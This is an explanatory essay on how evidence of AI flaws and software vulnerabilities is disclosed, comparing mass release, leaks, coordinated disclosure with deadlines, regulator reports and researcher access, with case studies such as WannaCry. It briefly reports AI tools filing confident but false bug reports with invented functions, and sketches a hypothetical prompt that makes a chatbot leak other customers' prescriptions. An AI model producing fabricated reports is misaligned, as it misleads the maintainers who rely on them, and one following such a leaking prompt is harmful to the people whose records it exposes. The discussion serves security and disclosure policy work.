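# Mass Public Release versus Coordinated Disclosure of Evidence about Dangerous AI Behavior

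## What counts as evidence of dangerous AI behavior, and how can it come out?

In computer security and AI safety, disclosure means telling other people about a defect in a system. It is hard to do well because the person who finds a defect usually cannot repair it, and a description that helps someone repair the defect may also help someone attack the system. Disclosure practices range from mass release to coordinated disclosure. In mass release, the finder publishes raw records or full technical details to everyone at once, with little or no selection. In coordinated disclosure, the finder first tells the party that can fix the defect, and tells the public after a fix or an agreed deadline.

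Software security has longer experience than AI with both public release and coordinated disclosure. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated reports between finders and software makers since 1988. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* describes the process as repeatedly asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is "no one". AI researchers have borrowed much of this practice, but it fits imperfectly because evidence of harmful AI behavior, unlike a software bug, is often a conversation with a person. Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* lists bad mental health advice and non-consensual intimate imagery among the harms that AI systems already cause. A full record of either would expose the victim as well as the system.

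Comparing the ways to disclose such evidence therefore requires three measures. Privacy damage is the harm to people whose names, words or circumstances appear in the records. It depends on how many people a reader could recognize and what the records reveal about them, and deleting the original does not undo it once copies exist. Misuse risk is the chance that others copy or exploit what a disclosure reveals. It is mostly a judgment, which the finder has to make before knowing who will read the material. Correction time, the only one of the three with a unit, is the number of days from when someone able to act is first notified until the harmful behavior stops or falls substantially.

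### Flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces an open-source form for reporting problems with AI systems and defines four terms for it. The broadest is *flaw*, which means a set of conditions or behaviors that allows someone or something to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. A behavior can therefore count as a flaw even if the developer has no written rule against it. It also doesn't need to have hurt anyone yet. An *incident* is a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation.

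The other two terms, *hazard* and *vulnerability*, share one definition, "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident". The difference is that safety engineers talk of hazards and security professionals of vulnerabilities. That distinction is not enough for deciding what to publish, because the decision depends heavily on whether an attacker is involved. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners, defines a vulnerability as a weakness "that can be exploited". So a vulnerability is best understood as a flaw that an attacker can use to make a system do what it should not, and a hazard as the broader danger, with or without an attacker.

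In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy chain's customer chatbot sometimes tells people to stop taking their blood-pressure pills. This is a flaw, and it is a hazard as long as nobody has received the advice. It becomes an incident when a customer follows the advice and ends up in hospital. Separately, a stranger can make the chatbot reveal another customer's prescriptions by typing a certain passage. This is a vulnerability, and it becomes a security incident the first time someone steals a prescription list. People who fill in the form by Longpre and colleagues answer yes or no to whether harm has already occurred and whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. The two answers classify the report as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard.

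Sources differ on where a hazard becomes an incident. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, an OECD paper by Perset and Aranda (2024), reserves "incident" for actual harm and counts near misses as hazards. Suppose the chatbot gives its bad advice and the customer ignores it. Longpre and colleagues would call this an incident because the advice broke the pharmacy's policy, while Perset and Aranda would call it a hazard. The wider definition of "incident" suits disclosure better, since someone with proof of a near miss faces the same choice of whom to tell as someone with proof of actual harm.

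Anything these four terms describe can also be *transferable*, meaning that the same flaw appears in several developers' systems at once. Longpre and Appel say this happens often. Telling only one developer then leaves the other developers' customers exposed, while telling the public informs attackers of every affected system.

### Four kinds of evidence

The evidence someone holds matters as much as what the system did. The pharmacy chatbot could leave four quite different kinds of evidence.

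*Reproduction details* are the prompts, code or steps that let a reader reproduce the behavior. In this example, they are the passage that unlocks other people's prescriptions. The passage identifies nobody, so publishing it doesn't itself reveal anyone's records, but any reader can paste it into the chatbot until the company fixes the flaw. Reproduction details are the evidence that carries the risk of misuse, and they are also what an engineer most wants.

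*Records of real users' conversations*, by contrast, mainly endanger privacy. Suppose a contractor who reviews chats keeps copies of 4,000 in which the chatbot advised stopping a medicine. Those chats prove that the harm reached real people, which no laboratory test can do. They also contain diagnoses, family details and enough other facts to identify many customers even with the names removed. Some logs carry misuse risk as well, because a user's own messages may be a recipe for misuse. A reporter can sometimes avoid copying conversations. The form of Longpre and colleagues has an optional field for a session identifier, which the developer can use to find the exchange in its own logs.

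*Internal company documents* are harder to classify. Suppose an engineer reports the bad advice in a message thread on March 15, and a manager puts off the repair until autumn. The messages alone wouldn't help an attacker or expose a customer. But the thread would carry a misuse risk if the engineer's test prompts were attached, and a privacy risk if sample chats were. Even without attachments, it names junior staff who may have done nothing wrong. Internal documents can also show what the company knew and when, which other kinds of evidence rarely can.

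*Aggregate statistics* usually carry neither risk. Publishing "In 12,000 test conversations about blood-pressure drugs, the chatbot advised stopping the drug in 36" harms nobody, and an attacker would learn almost nothing from it. A table broken down so finely that a cell holds one person is an exception. Frequencies matter more for AI than for ordinary software because the same prompt can produce a good answer today and a bad one tomorrow. Longpre and Appel recommend that reports about a system's outputs include how often the undesirable output appears for relevant prompts. However, outsiders cannot check a bare number, and an engineer cannot repair anything from it alone.

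### The channels and the people who use them

Mass release needs nobody else's agreement, so anyone with a copy of the evidence can do it, whether a user with screenshots, an employee with an archive, or a researcher with a working attack. Longpre and colleagues observe that many jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety rules) end up on social media. Software security has a principled version of mass release called full disclosure, which means publishing all details of a vulnerability as early as possible.

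A leak is an unauthorized release of internal material, typically by a current or former employee or contractor. In a selective leak, the source gives the material to chosen recipients, most often journalists, who can verify it, ask the company for comment and publish only part of it. People who appear in the records depend on those recipients to handle the material carefully. An employee who posts the whole archive publicly online is also leaking, but the effect is that of a mass release.

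Outside researchers usually use coordinated disclosure, and users can too. The finder reports privately, and everyone who knows agrees not to publish for a period called an embargo. Transferable flaws make an embargo harder to keep because several developers have to know about them, and CISA warns that embargoes with many participants are more likely to end in a leak.

Reports to regulators usually come from developers, because the law requires them, though employees and users can also complain to an authority. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities, not to the public. Companies volunteer little without such duties. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents to the securities filings of the companies involved and found that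 the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of them.

Researcher access gives outsiders permission and the technical means to test a system or study data about its use. Unlike the other routes, it produces evidence that nobody had before. Longpre and Appel distinguish evaluators inside the company, evaluators under contract to it, and independent ones. Independent evaluators have the least to lose by publishing a bad result, but they are in the weakest legal position because a developer's terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection. This has led to demands for a safe harbor, a developer's promise not to sue or ban researchers who test its systems in good faith.

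### Who is told, how much, and when

CERT/CC's *Public Awareness* treats disclosure as involving three choices, the "audience, timing, and amount of information released", which can vary from one report to the next. Arguments about disclosure tend to reduce these to a single choice between public and private. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), for example, summarizes the view of Shayne Longpre, then a doctoral student at MIT, that AI flaws are either emailed discreetly to the developer and vanish, or are posted on social media as a public shaming, and that neither ensures a fix.

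Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, decides separately who is told, what they are told, and when. Under a trial policy that Willis (2025) announced, the public learns within about a week that a report exists, which supplier received it, which product it concerns, and when the 90-day deadline expires. Only the supplier receives the technical details until the deadline, or until 30 days after a fix if the fix comes before the deadline. During those weeks the report does not fit neatly into either "public" or "private", and it does not need to. Google Project Zero (2019) holds that announcing that a vulnerability exists is usually not equivalent to disclosing it in detail, because every complex program has vulnerabilities.

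Each channel comes with its own habitual setting of the three, although a careful holder can often change it.

| Channel | Who learns first | How much they see | When the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass release | Everyone | All or nearly all | At once |
| Selective leak | A chosen recipient, usually a journalist | Whatever the source copied; readers see a selection | When the recipient publishes |
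| Coordinated disclosure | The party able to fix the flaw | Full details; the public may get fewer | After a fix or a deadline |
| Report to a regulator | The authority | What the law or the authority requires | Later, in part, or never |
| Researcher access | The researchers | Test results or usage data; readers mostly see statistics | When the study appears |

Separating the choices matters because they affect different measures. Privacy damage and misuse risk depend mainly on how much the holder shows, while correction time depends more on who hears of the flaw and when. A researcher could publish the chatbot's error rate today and send the prompts only to the pharmacy, with little privacy damage, misuse risk or delay in correction.

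However, CERT/CC notes that disclosure is meant to prompt action, and fails if the recipient gets too little detail to act. The obvious way to provide enough detail while limiting the risks is to prepare several versions of one finding. Longpre and colleagues designed their system so that developers receive full technical details and incident databases receive only public information. Because even possessing sexual abuse material involving children can be a crime, child-safety experts advised the team to have reporters send such evidence to the competent authorities and file a separate report without it. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) likewise favored sharing higher-level findings widely and detailed scenarios more narrowly.

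### Five dates

To say that one channel works faster than another, one has to know when the clock started. Five dates describe a case: the *event*, when the harmful behavior began; its *discovery* by someone who recognized it; *notice* to a party able to act, usually the developer; *publication*; and *correction*, when the behavior stopped or fell substantially. Then

correction time = date of correction − date of notice.

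Suppose the pharmacy chatbot starts giving its bad advice on March 1. A tester notices on April 10, writes to the company on April 12, sees the behavior stop on May 2 and publishes on June 1. The correction time, counted from the company's first notice, is 20 days. If the message thread of March 15 then surfaces, it shows that the company had notice four weeks before the tester wrote. The correction time becomes 48 days, although nothing about the tester's channel has changed. Leaks are especially prone to this effect because leaked documents often concern what a company already knew, so a long correction time may reflect the months before the leak. The problem takes another form with a mass release, where publication and notice are the same event if nobody warned the developer beforehand.

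"A party able to act" can also be hard to find. CERT/CC describes a weakness that no single supplier could fix, because it affected all classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) trained with gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors.

The date of correction also needs a careful definition. Willis argues that users are safe only once they have installed a fix, however early the supplier wrote it. A chatbot on a company's own servers avoids most of that delay, but a fix may make its bad answers rarer without eliminating them. A fall from 36 bad answers in 12,000 to 1 would surely count as correction, while a fall to 25 probably would not, and where to draw the line between them is a matter of judgment.

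Even software security, after decades of record-keeping, mostly lacks dates for when vulnerabilities were reported and patched. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, examined 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They found a disclosure date for 98%, evidence of a patch for 15.7%, and a date of report to the supplier for none. Many of the exploitation dates were also unreliable. 1,041 fell on days when a catalog listed or imported entries in bulk, so they probably show when the catalog was updated rather than when the attack happened. Records of AI harm often lack a start date too. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to filings, 1,036 have a date for when the harm began, and the other 865 have only the date under which a database lists them.

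When the date of notice is missing, the publication date is the next best starting point, but a figure counted from publication should be labeled that way. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy keep their intervals strictly separate because figures can't be compared if the starting point changes from case to case without a label.

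## How does coordinated disclosure work in software, and do deadlines speed up fixes?

Coordinated disclosure has deadlines because private reporting without them mostly failed. Bruce Schneier, in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), tells the history from the researchers' side. At first, researchers sent details to software companies, which ignored the reports and sometimes threatened to sue. Then they announced that a vulnerability existed but withheld the details, and companies dismissed it as "theoretical" until someone used it in an attack. Companies started fixing vulnerabilities only when researchers published everything, often on Bugtraq, a public mailing list.

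Google Project Zero describes something similar to Schneier's account, which one might discount because he was campaigning for full disclosure. For more than a decade before the team existed, its researchers let vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came.

### The argument over full disclosure

Schneier argued that a vulnerability hurts a company's customers much more than it hurts the company, so a shrewd company treats it as a publicity problem. Publishing the vulnerability makes the publicity worse, and a quick fix becomes the company's easiest option. He also argued that secrecy doesn't protect customers for long, because attackers find vulnerabilities on their own.

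The companies thought that researchers who published details of software flaws were arming criminals. In October 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response center, called the practice "information anarchy". According to *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (Schneier, 2001), Culp claimed that everyone would be safer if researchers kept the details to themselves. The companies had a good point about ordinary users. Most people lack the time or skill to protect themselves, so they have to wait for the supplier's fix however much they know (Rich, 2007, *How Full Disclosure is Like Torture*). Marcus Ranum, another security specialist, saw disclosure as a marketing ploy that had created a "grey-market economy in exploits" (working attack code), according to a notice on Bugtraq (smcalearney, 2007, *seeking comments on disclosure articles*).

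The risk to customers of keeping reported flaws secret for three months depends largely on how often attackers already know about them. If they often do, customers spend those months in danger without knowing it. Google Project Zero can't give a rate, but it thinks attackers and researchers find the same flaws regularly enough to base its policy on this.

The compromise was to keep the details private for a fixed time. CERT/CC (2000) announced on Bugtraq that from October 9 it would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch (an update that repairs the flaw) existed. Government Technology reported that it would still not publish exploits. Schneier accepted this kind of arrangement, but only as long as full disclosure remained a threat. Shostack + Friends Blog's *"Faux" Disclosure* (2006) argues more sharply that suppliers respond to the threat of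 publication and its effect on their customers. If that's right, a finder who sets a credible date can get most of the benefit without publishing an unfixed flaw.

### One report from start to finish

Google Project Zero reported five vulnerabilities to Oracle on August 10, 2026, according to *Reporting Transparency*, the team's public list of its reports. The vulnerabilities were in VirtualBox, an Oracle program that runs one operating system inside another. This case went smoothly.

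The finder sends the report to the supplier's security contact. It describes the flaw in technical detail, and Project Zero's reports also state the deadline, which here was November 8. The supplier then acknowledges the report. *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) describes this acknowledgment as part of a bargain. Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, says the finder offers insight and confidentiality and expects a prompt response and public credit in return.

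Next, the supplier's engineers check whether the flaw is real and affects security. If they decide not to fix it, Google Project Zero publishes the details along with its own assessment of the supplier's answer, reasoning that a bug that doesn't affect security needn't be kept secret. The team has seen suppliers evaluate its reports much more carefully as a result.

A supplier that accepts the report writes, tests and ships a patch. Oracle shipped its patch on September 15, day 36. Finders often help at this stage. In several Project Zero cases, the first patch was incomplete or introduced another vulnerability.

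The flaw also needs an identifier, usually a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, so that people can tell which flaw a patch or warning refers to. Some suppliers can issue these numbers themselves. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives them the first chance to do so, and CERT/CC issues one if no affected supplier can or will. An advisory then tells users which products have the flaw and what to install. CERT/CC writes its own advisories and includes the supplier's statement even when the two disagree.

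The full technical details come last. Under Project Zero's 30-day rule, the VirtualBox details were due on October 15.

CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* counts the 45 days from the first attempt to contact the supplier, even if the supplier never answers. A finder who gets no reply can ask CERT/CC for help in reaching the supplier, or can give notice and publish an advisory alone. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws that the company finds in other people's software, sets no strict timetable, so a slow supplier has no date to work toward. OpenAI usually waits for the supplier's consent before publishing, though it may publish without consent if the supplier is unreachable or unlikely to act.

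### Forty-five days or ninety

CERT/CC still uses the 45-day disclosure deadline it announced in 2000. It publishes sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix requires a change to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system. It has considered shorter deadlines, but thinks 45 days is already tough for a large organization and that a shorter period wouldn't realistically help.

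Google Project Zero could extend its 90-day deadline by up to 14 days if a supplier committed to shipping a fix in that time. For flaws that attackers were already exploiting, the deadline was seven days. CERT/CC's stated deadline for ordinary cases is half as long as Project Zero's. But CERT/CC negotiates dates with suppliers, while Project Zero lists only 10 extensions beyond its normal rules in 2,103 cases, so a supplier may well find the 90-day deadline harder to extend.

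Project Zero began its early announcements of new reports in July 2025 because the 90-day deadline didn't cover the delay between a supplier having a fix and users receiving it. A graphics chip maker may have a fix ready, but a phone's owner remains at risk until the phone maker builds it into an update. Willis calls this delay the "upstream patch gap". The early notice prompts phone makers to start asking the chip maker about a fix. Willis concedes that suppliers whose products go straight to users gain nothing from this and may get unwelcome attention, but these suppliers had become a minority of those receiving the team's reports.

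It is hard to tell whether the change worked. Project Zero's list has a column for the date when the first known user's device received protection, but the entry is "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 reports from 2026 that were listed as closed as of November 3.

### Why embargoes break when many companies are involved

A flaw in a shared component may need fixes from dozens of companies, and coordinators disagree about whom to tell early. CERT/CC tells anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution. This often includes outside experts, suppliers whose products are safe, and operators of critical infrastructure at risk. By default, Google Project Zero tells only the party responsible for the fix. In its experience, wider sharing under embargo increases the risk of leaks, slows patches, and leads to inconsistent decisions about whom to include.

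When only a few companies are told of a flaw early, some others learn of it at the same time as attackers. Sometimes the repair is too large to finish by the deadline. Project Zero's longest extension, to 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of processors from Intel and other makers.

Open-source software has a further problem because its developers often work in public. Google Project Zero considers a public change to the source code usually equivalent to disclosure, even if nobody labels it a security fix, because attackers study such changes. An embargo can therefore end the day a developer posts the fix, before anyone has installed it. AI has made this worse. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) covers an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can turn public clues into working exploits. Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day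 vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI* reports that in 2026 almost every Linux distribution (a packaged version of the operating system) faced two serious flaws, Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, before patches were widely available.

### Do deadlines make suppliers faster?

The best-known measurement comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010). They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq, to study flaws that vendors had not yet patched. They estimated that making a flaw public raised the chance of a patch appearing at any given moment by nearly two and a half times.

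The data that the four researchers made available are less clear. Shape of Code's 2016 blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* re-examines records from the US National Vulnerability Database for 2001 to 2003. In the raw data, suppliers patched publicly disclosed flaws more slowly than privately reported ones, possibly because finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and suppliers fix those first.

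To adjust for this, the blogger used a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard method for studying waiting times when some of the waits have not ended. The model accounts for severity, year, supplier size, and whether the software is open source. The blogger concluded that patches took 35% longer on average after a private report, which would support the popular view that publicity speeds up patches.

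However, this conclusion looks backwards. In a Cox model of the time until a patch, a positive coefficient means that patches come sooner, and the combined coefficient for private reporting is positive on average. Unless that variable is coded in the opposite way from its description, the model implies that suppliers patched faster after private reports. For a flaw of average severity, the published coefficients put the rate of patching after a private report at about 2.8 times the public rate in 2001, 1.4 times in 2002 and 0.7 times in 2003. Only the 2003 figure fits the popular view. The model also fits the data poorly, as the blogger acknowledges. The original study deserves more weight than a quick re-analysis, but its figure of two and a half probably does not hold generally.

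Google Project Zero's own figures are more recent. Between February 2015, when it introduced the 14-day extension, and July 2025, the team counted 1,927 reports with a 90-day deadline:

| Outcome | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed within 90 days | 1,629 | 84.5% |
| Fixed in the 14-day extension | 238 | 12.4% |
| Published without a patch | 60 | 3.1% |

The count includes only reports with the status "New" or "Fixed", so it leaves out those that a supplier declined to fix.

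The middle row is the most informative. Suppliers had left 298 flaws unfixed at day 90, and they fixed 80% of those in the next two weeks. So many slow repairs are unlikely to have finished then by chance, so suppliers evidently plan around the deadline, although this doesn't show how long they would have taken without one.

Some suppliers hardly need a deadline. The 57 closed reports from 2026 have a median fix time of 42 days, but the developers of FreeType, an open-source program for drawing text, fixed four flaws within four days each. Samsung's mobile division took 36 to 77 days to fix each of eight flaws. Another 44 reports were still open and within their deadlines, so the median will change as they close. Six more had passed their deadlines without a fix. Five of them concerned Android or Google's Pixel phones, and the oldest two had been open for 231 days.

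None of these figures comes from an experiment that randomly assigned deadlines to flaws, so several possible explanations are hard to separate. Finders choose which flaws to publish, and severity affects both that choice and the speed of the fix. It is also hard to distinguish the effect of publication from the effect of the threat of publication. CERT/CC's 45-day rule was already in force throughout 2001 to 2003, so a supplier that received a "private" report through CERT/CC knew that publicity was coming. The comparison is therefore closer to one between immediate publicity and publicity a few weeks later, and it can't measure the effect of permanent secrecy.

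Project Zero's record has no comparison group. The team saw one vendor respond 40% faster over seven years, but that vendor may have improved for reasons other than the deadline. Project Zero's reports are also unusually good, often include a suggested fix, and carry Google's name, so an unknown researcher who set the same deadline might get a slower response.

Deadlines can also delay other fixes. Google Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized its reports over others that had no deadline. If an engineer fixes a Project Zero flaw two weeks sooner by postponing a worse one, the team's figures improve but users may be less safe. Deadlines probably speed up the fixes they apply to, given the bunching after day 90 and the team's earlier experience without deadlines, but it is much less certain that they shorten fix times across all flaws.

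### What AI-found bugs did to deadlines in 2026

In 2026 AI systems found vulnerabilities faster than people could repair them. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed that year passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero was finding several flaws a week in software where it had once found a few a year.

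Open-source maintainers did much of the work of handling vulnerability reports. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer tool with many billions of installations. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an early wave of AI-written reports that were confident, polite and false. One included an invented function and a crash that never happened. On February 1, 2026, Stenberg stopped paying rewards for reports. The quality then improved, but the volume stayed high. Technically correct reports can take hours or days to assess because many real bugs have no security importance, whereas a false report may be quick to reject. Several people also find the same bug with the same AI tools and each report it. Once Stenberg's team confirms a vulnerability, the repair is usually quick.

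Figures from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, show the same strain on a larger scale. By May 22, 2026, the company had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to open-source projects and knew of patches for 97 (quoted in Openwall, 2026). By November 2, it had reported 5,087, of which maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629. Between those dates, there were more than six new reports for every new patch. Many of the reports were recent, though, and 3,225 of the 5,087 had gone to maintainers without an independent check, so some may be false alarms. Anthropic also had a backlog of unreported findings. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of its findings, but only 1,862 of the findings that went through those firms had reached maintainers.

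Although the people who fix flaws are so busy, Project Zero and Anthropic both announced shorter deadlines in November 2026 because they no longer expected a flaw to stay secret for three months. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that other models are increasingly likely to find a bug that one model can find, and that the company was seeing more of these rediscoveries. VulnCheck, a security company that examined Anthropic's published findings, describes a flaw that another organization, AISLE, had found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic reported it. Schneier and the software companies had disagreed partly about how often such rediscoveries happen, and AI has moved the answer closer to Schneier's view.

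Project Zero's new policy also ends the 14-day extension and the 30-day wait after a fix. The team now publishes a fixed number of days after the report, whether or not the supplier has fixed the flaw. Silvanovich gives two reasons. Attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details after a fix protects few people. The team also receives too many reports to keep negotiating over whether each flaw counts as fixed. Until the deadline is shortened, however, the new rule will delay some publications. If a supplier fixes a flaw on day 10, the details used to appear on day 40 and will now appear on day 90.

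| Finder or coordinator | Days from report to publication | Room for more time |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 | Case by case |
| Google Project Zero, before November 13, 2026 | 90, or 30 days after a fix that met the deadline | 14 days if a fix was coming |
| Google Project Zero, from November 13, 2026 | 90, falling to 60 on February 2, 2027, and 30 on January 3, 2028 | Rare exceptions, as for Spectre and Meltdown |
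| Anthropic, from January 1, 2027 | 30 for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | 14 days on request if work is under way |
| OpenAI | No fixed number | Case by case |

Suppliers would have to fix flaws much faster to meet a 30-day deadline. Of the 57 flaws from 2026 with known fix times, suppliers fixed 36 within 60 days and 19 within 30. At that pace, a 30-day deadline would have made two-thirds of them public before a fix existed. Suppliers told Project Zero that sudden cuts to the deadline could expose users in this way. They also warned that a company facing an impossible deadline might stop trying to meet it, and that short deadlines could lead companies to fix minor flaws before serious ones reported by others. Project Zero is shortening its deadline in stages because of these objections.

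Anthropic's policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, is more accommodating to maintainers. The company includes a suggested patch where it can, and agrees on a pace before sending many findings to one project. The policy also provides for taking a case to an outside coordinator after 15 days without a response. But Anthropic had not always enforced its existing 90-day deadline. In November 2026, it still held unpublished reports of high- and critical-severity flaws that were past the deadline, and it gave those maintainers 30 more days. The threat of publication is less effective once suppliers see that the deadline can slip.

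Others doubt that the number of days is still the main problem. Valsorda argues that private reports have lost most of their value, since maintainers and attackers can run the same models, and that the work is now deciding which findings are real. Writing for the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that disclosure still needs a process run by people who trust each other, however fast AI is. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that OpenAI's five-stage plan for AI-found flaws lets maintainers decide who learns of them first.

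This suggests that a deadline works best on a company that could fix a flaw but has been putting it off. It does much less for a small volunteer team with hundreds of reports to read, which needs help sorting them and fixing the flaws. Rushing a fix is also risky. Hendrix and Faler list outages at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency during one week of November 2026, and take them as a sign that rushed patches were breaking things.

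## Does publishing the details help attackers and imitators?

Deadlines and embargoes only make sense if publication helps someone do harm. Publication can alert attackers to a flaw, or give them a working tool so they don't have to turn the flaw into an attack themselves. Publicity can also lead ordinary people with no intention of attacking anything to try the behavior. A notice that the pharmacy chatbot described earlier can leak prescriptions, with no further detail, would send attackers looking for a way in. Publishing the exact passage would save them the search, and a popular screenshot of it would lead thousands of bored customers to try it.

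### Attacks before and after publication

*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) found that the number of attacks on the vulnerabilities it studied grew by a factor of between 2 and 100,000 after public disclosure. Bilge and Dumitras worked at Symantec, an antivirus company, and had records of which files 11 million computers had downloaded, and when. They searched these records for the first appearance of malicious files known to exploit particular vulnerabilities. For 18 vulnerabilities, attacks had begun between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with an average of 312 days, as eWeek reported.

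The upper end of that range is less alarming than it looks, because attackers mostly used these flaws against a few chosen targets before disclosure, so the starting numbers were tiny. Disclosure also tends to bring an advisory, a patch that attackers can study, and public attack code within days, and the study can't separate their effects. Publication also gave the people under attack during those 312 days their first chance to defend themselves.

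*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared flaws made public through full disclosure with those made public through limited disclosure. After full disclosure, the first attack was more likely to come early, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets, but the total volume of attacks did not change. An earlier study, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), used alerts from 960 clients of an American security company and found much the same pattern, except that total volume was slightly lower after immediate disclosure.

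Attacks can come sooner and reach more targets without becoming more numerous, probably because publicity also alerts defenders, so attacks on a published flaw both start and die out earlier. The earlier start is still bad for victims, since fewer of them have patched in the first days. Mitra and Ransbotham also found a larger effect when finders reported many vulnerabilities at once, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overworked defenders. If so, full disclosure was probably riskier in 2026, which had a record number of reports, than in the years they studied. However, neither study assigned flaws to a disclosure method at random.

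Attackers have become much faster since then. Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, reported that the average time from a patch to the first known exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. VulnCheck counted 884 vulnerabilities with first evidence of exploitation in 2025. About 29% of them showed evidence of exploitation on or before the day their CVE entries were published, up from about 24% in 2024. Publication can't have tipped off the first attackers in those cases. The other 71% had no known attacks until after publication.

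These figures cover only the small minority of flaws that somebody exploited, and Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that exploitation dates are often unreliable. The trend is still clear enough. The old argument for withholding attack code depended on attackers needing weeks of skilled work to turn a bare description into an attack. With AI, they no longer do, which is partly why Project Zero changed its policy.

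### The Shadow Brokers and WannaCry

A theft from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, shows what happens when attackers get finished tools. The NSA had found a flaw in how Windows computers share files and built a tool, EternalBlue, to exploit it. Former officials told the *Washington Post* that the agency used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw.

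In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted some stolen NSA tools online and offered to auction the rest. In January 2017 it advertised tools for Windows. The NSA, by then aware of the theft, warned Microsoft, according to the *Post*. Microsoft released a patch on March 14. On April 14 the Shadow Brokers published the Windows tools for anyone to download, and within two weeks internet scans found tens of thousands of computers with an NSA back door from the same collection.

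WannaCry began to spread on May 12, 28 days after the dump and 59 days after the patch. The program encrypted a computer's files, demanded a ransom and used EternalBlue to copy itself to other machines. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's 236 trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments, according to the National Audit Office. The health department later put the cost to the service at £92 million. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, stopped most of the spread on the first day by registering a web address that WannaCry checked before running.

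The victims had not applied a fix that had been available for two months. The National Audit Office reported that every infected health organization was running unpatched or unsupported Windows, although the health service's technology body had sent alerts in March and April. Carelessness was not always the reason, since hospitals run scanners and other equipment that they can't easily take offline, and owners of Windows XP without a paid support contract had no patch until after the outbreak started. But most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, and their owners could have installed the patch in March.

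In the month between the patch and the dump, anyone could study the patch to find the flaw, yet nobody is known to have used it for mass attacks. Those came only after the Shadow Brokers released a tool that experts had already made reliable. So in 2017 having a working tool mattered much more than knowing about the flaw, though the outcome might be very different today.

Patching would not have prevented all the damage. On June 27, 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program that also used EternalBlue. It could steal passwords from one unpatched machine and use them to enter patched machines on the same network. The White House put the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion.

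### When a government keeps a flaw to itself

The NSA's silence about EternalBlue was also a disclosure decision. The United States makes such decisions through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials from several agencies weigh whether to tell a supplier about a flaw or keep it secret for spying and law enforcement. They consider how many people use the product, how valuable the flaw is for intelligence, and how likely someone else is to find it. The process dates from around 2010, but the White House published its full charter only in November 2017, six months after WannaCry. The charter lets agencies keep some flaws out of the process, such as those they bought under a nondisclosure agreement.

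Outsiders can check very little about which software vulnerabilities US agencies disclose and which they keep secret. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the vulnerabilities it reviewed. That share is hard to interpret because one flaw like EternalBlue can matter more than a hundred minor ones. A short government report for 2023 counted 39 disclosures but gave no figure for the flaws that agencies kept.

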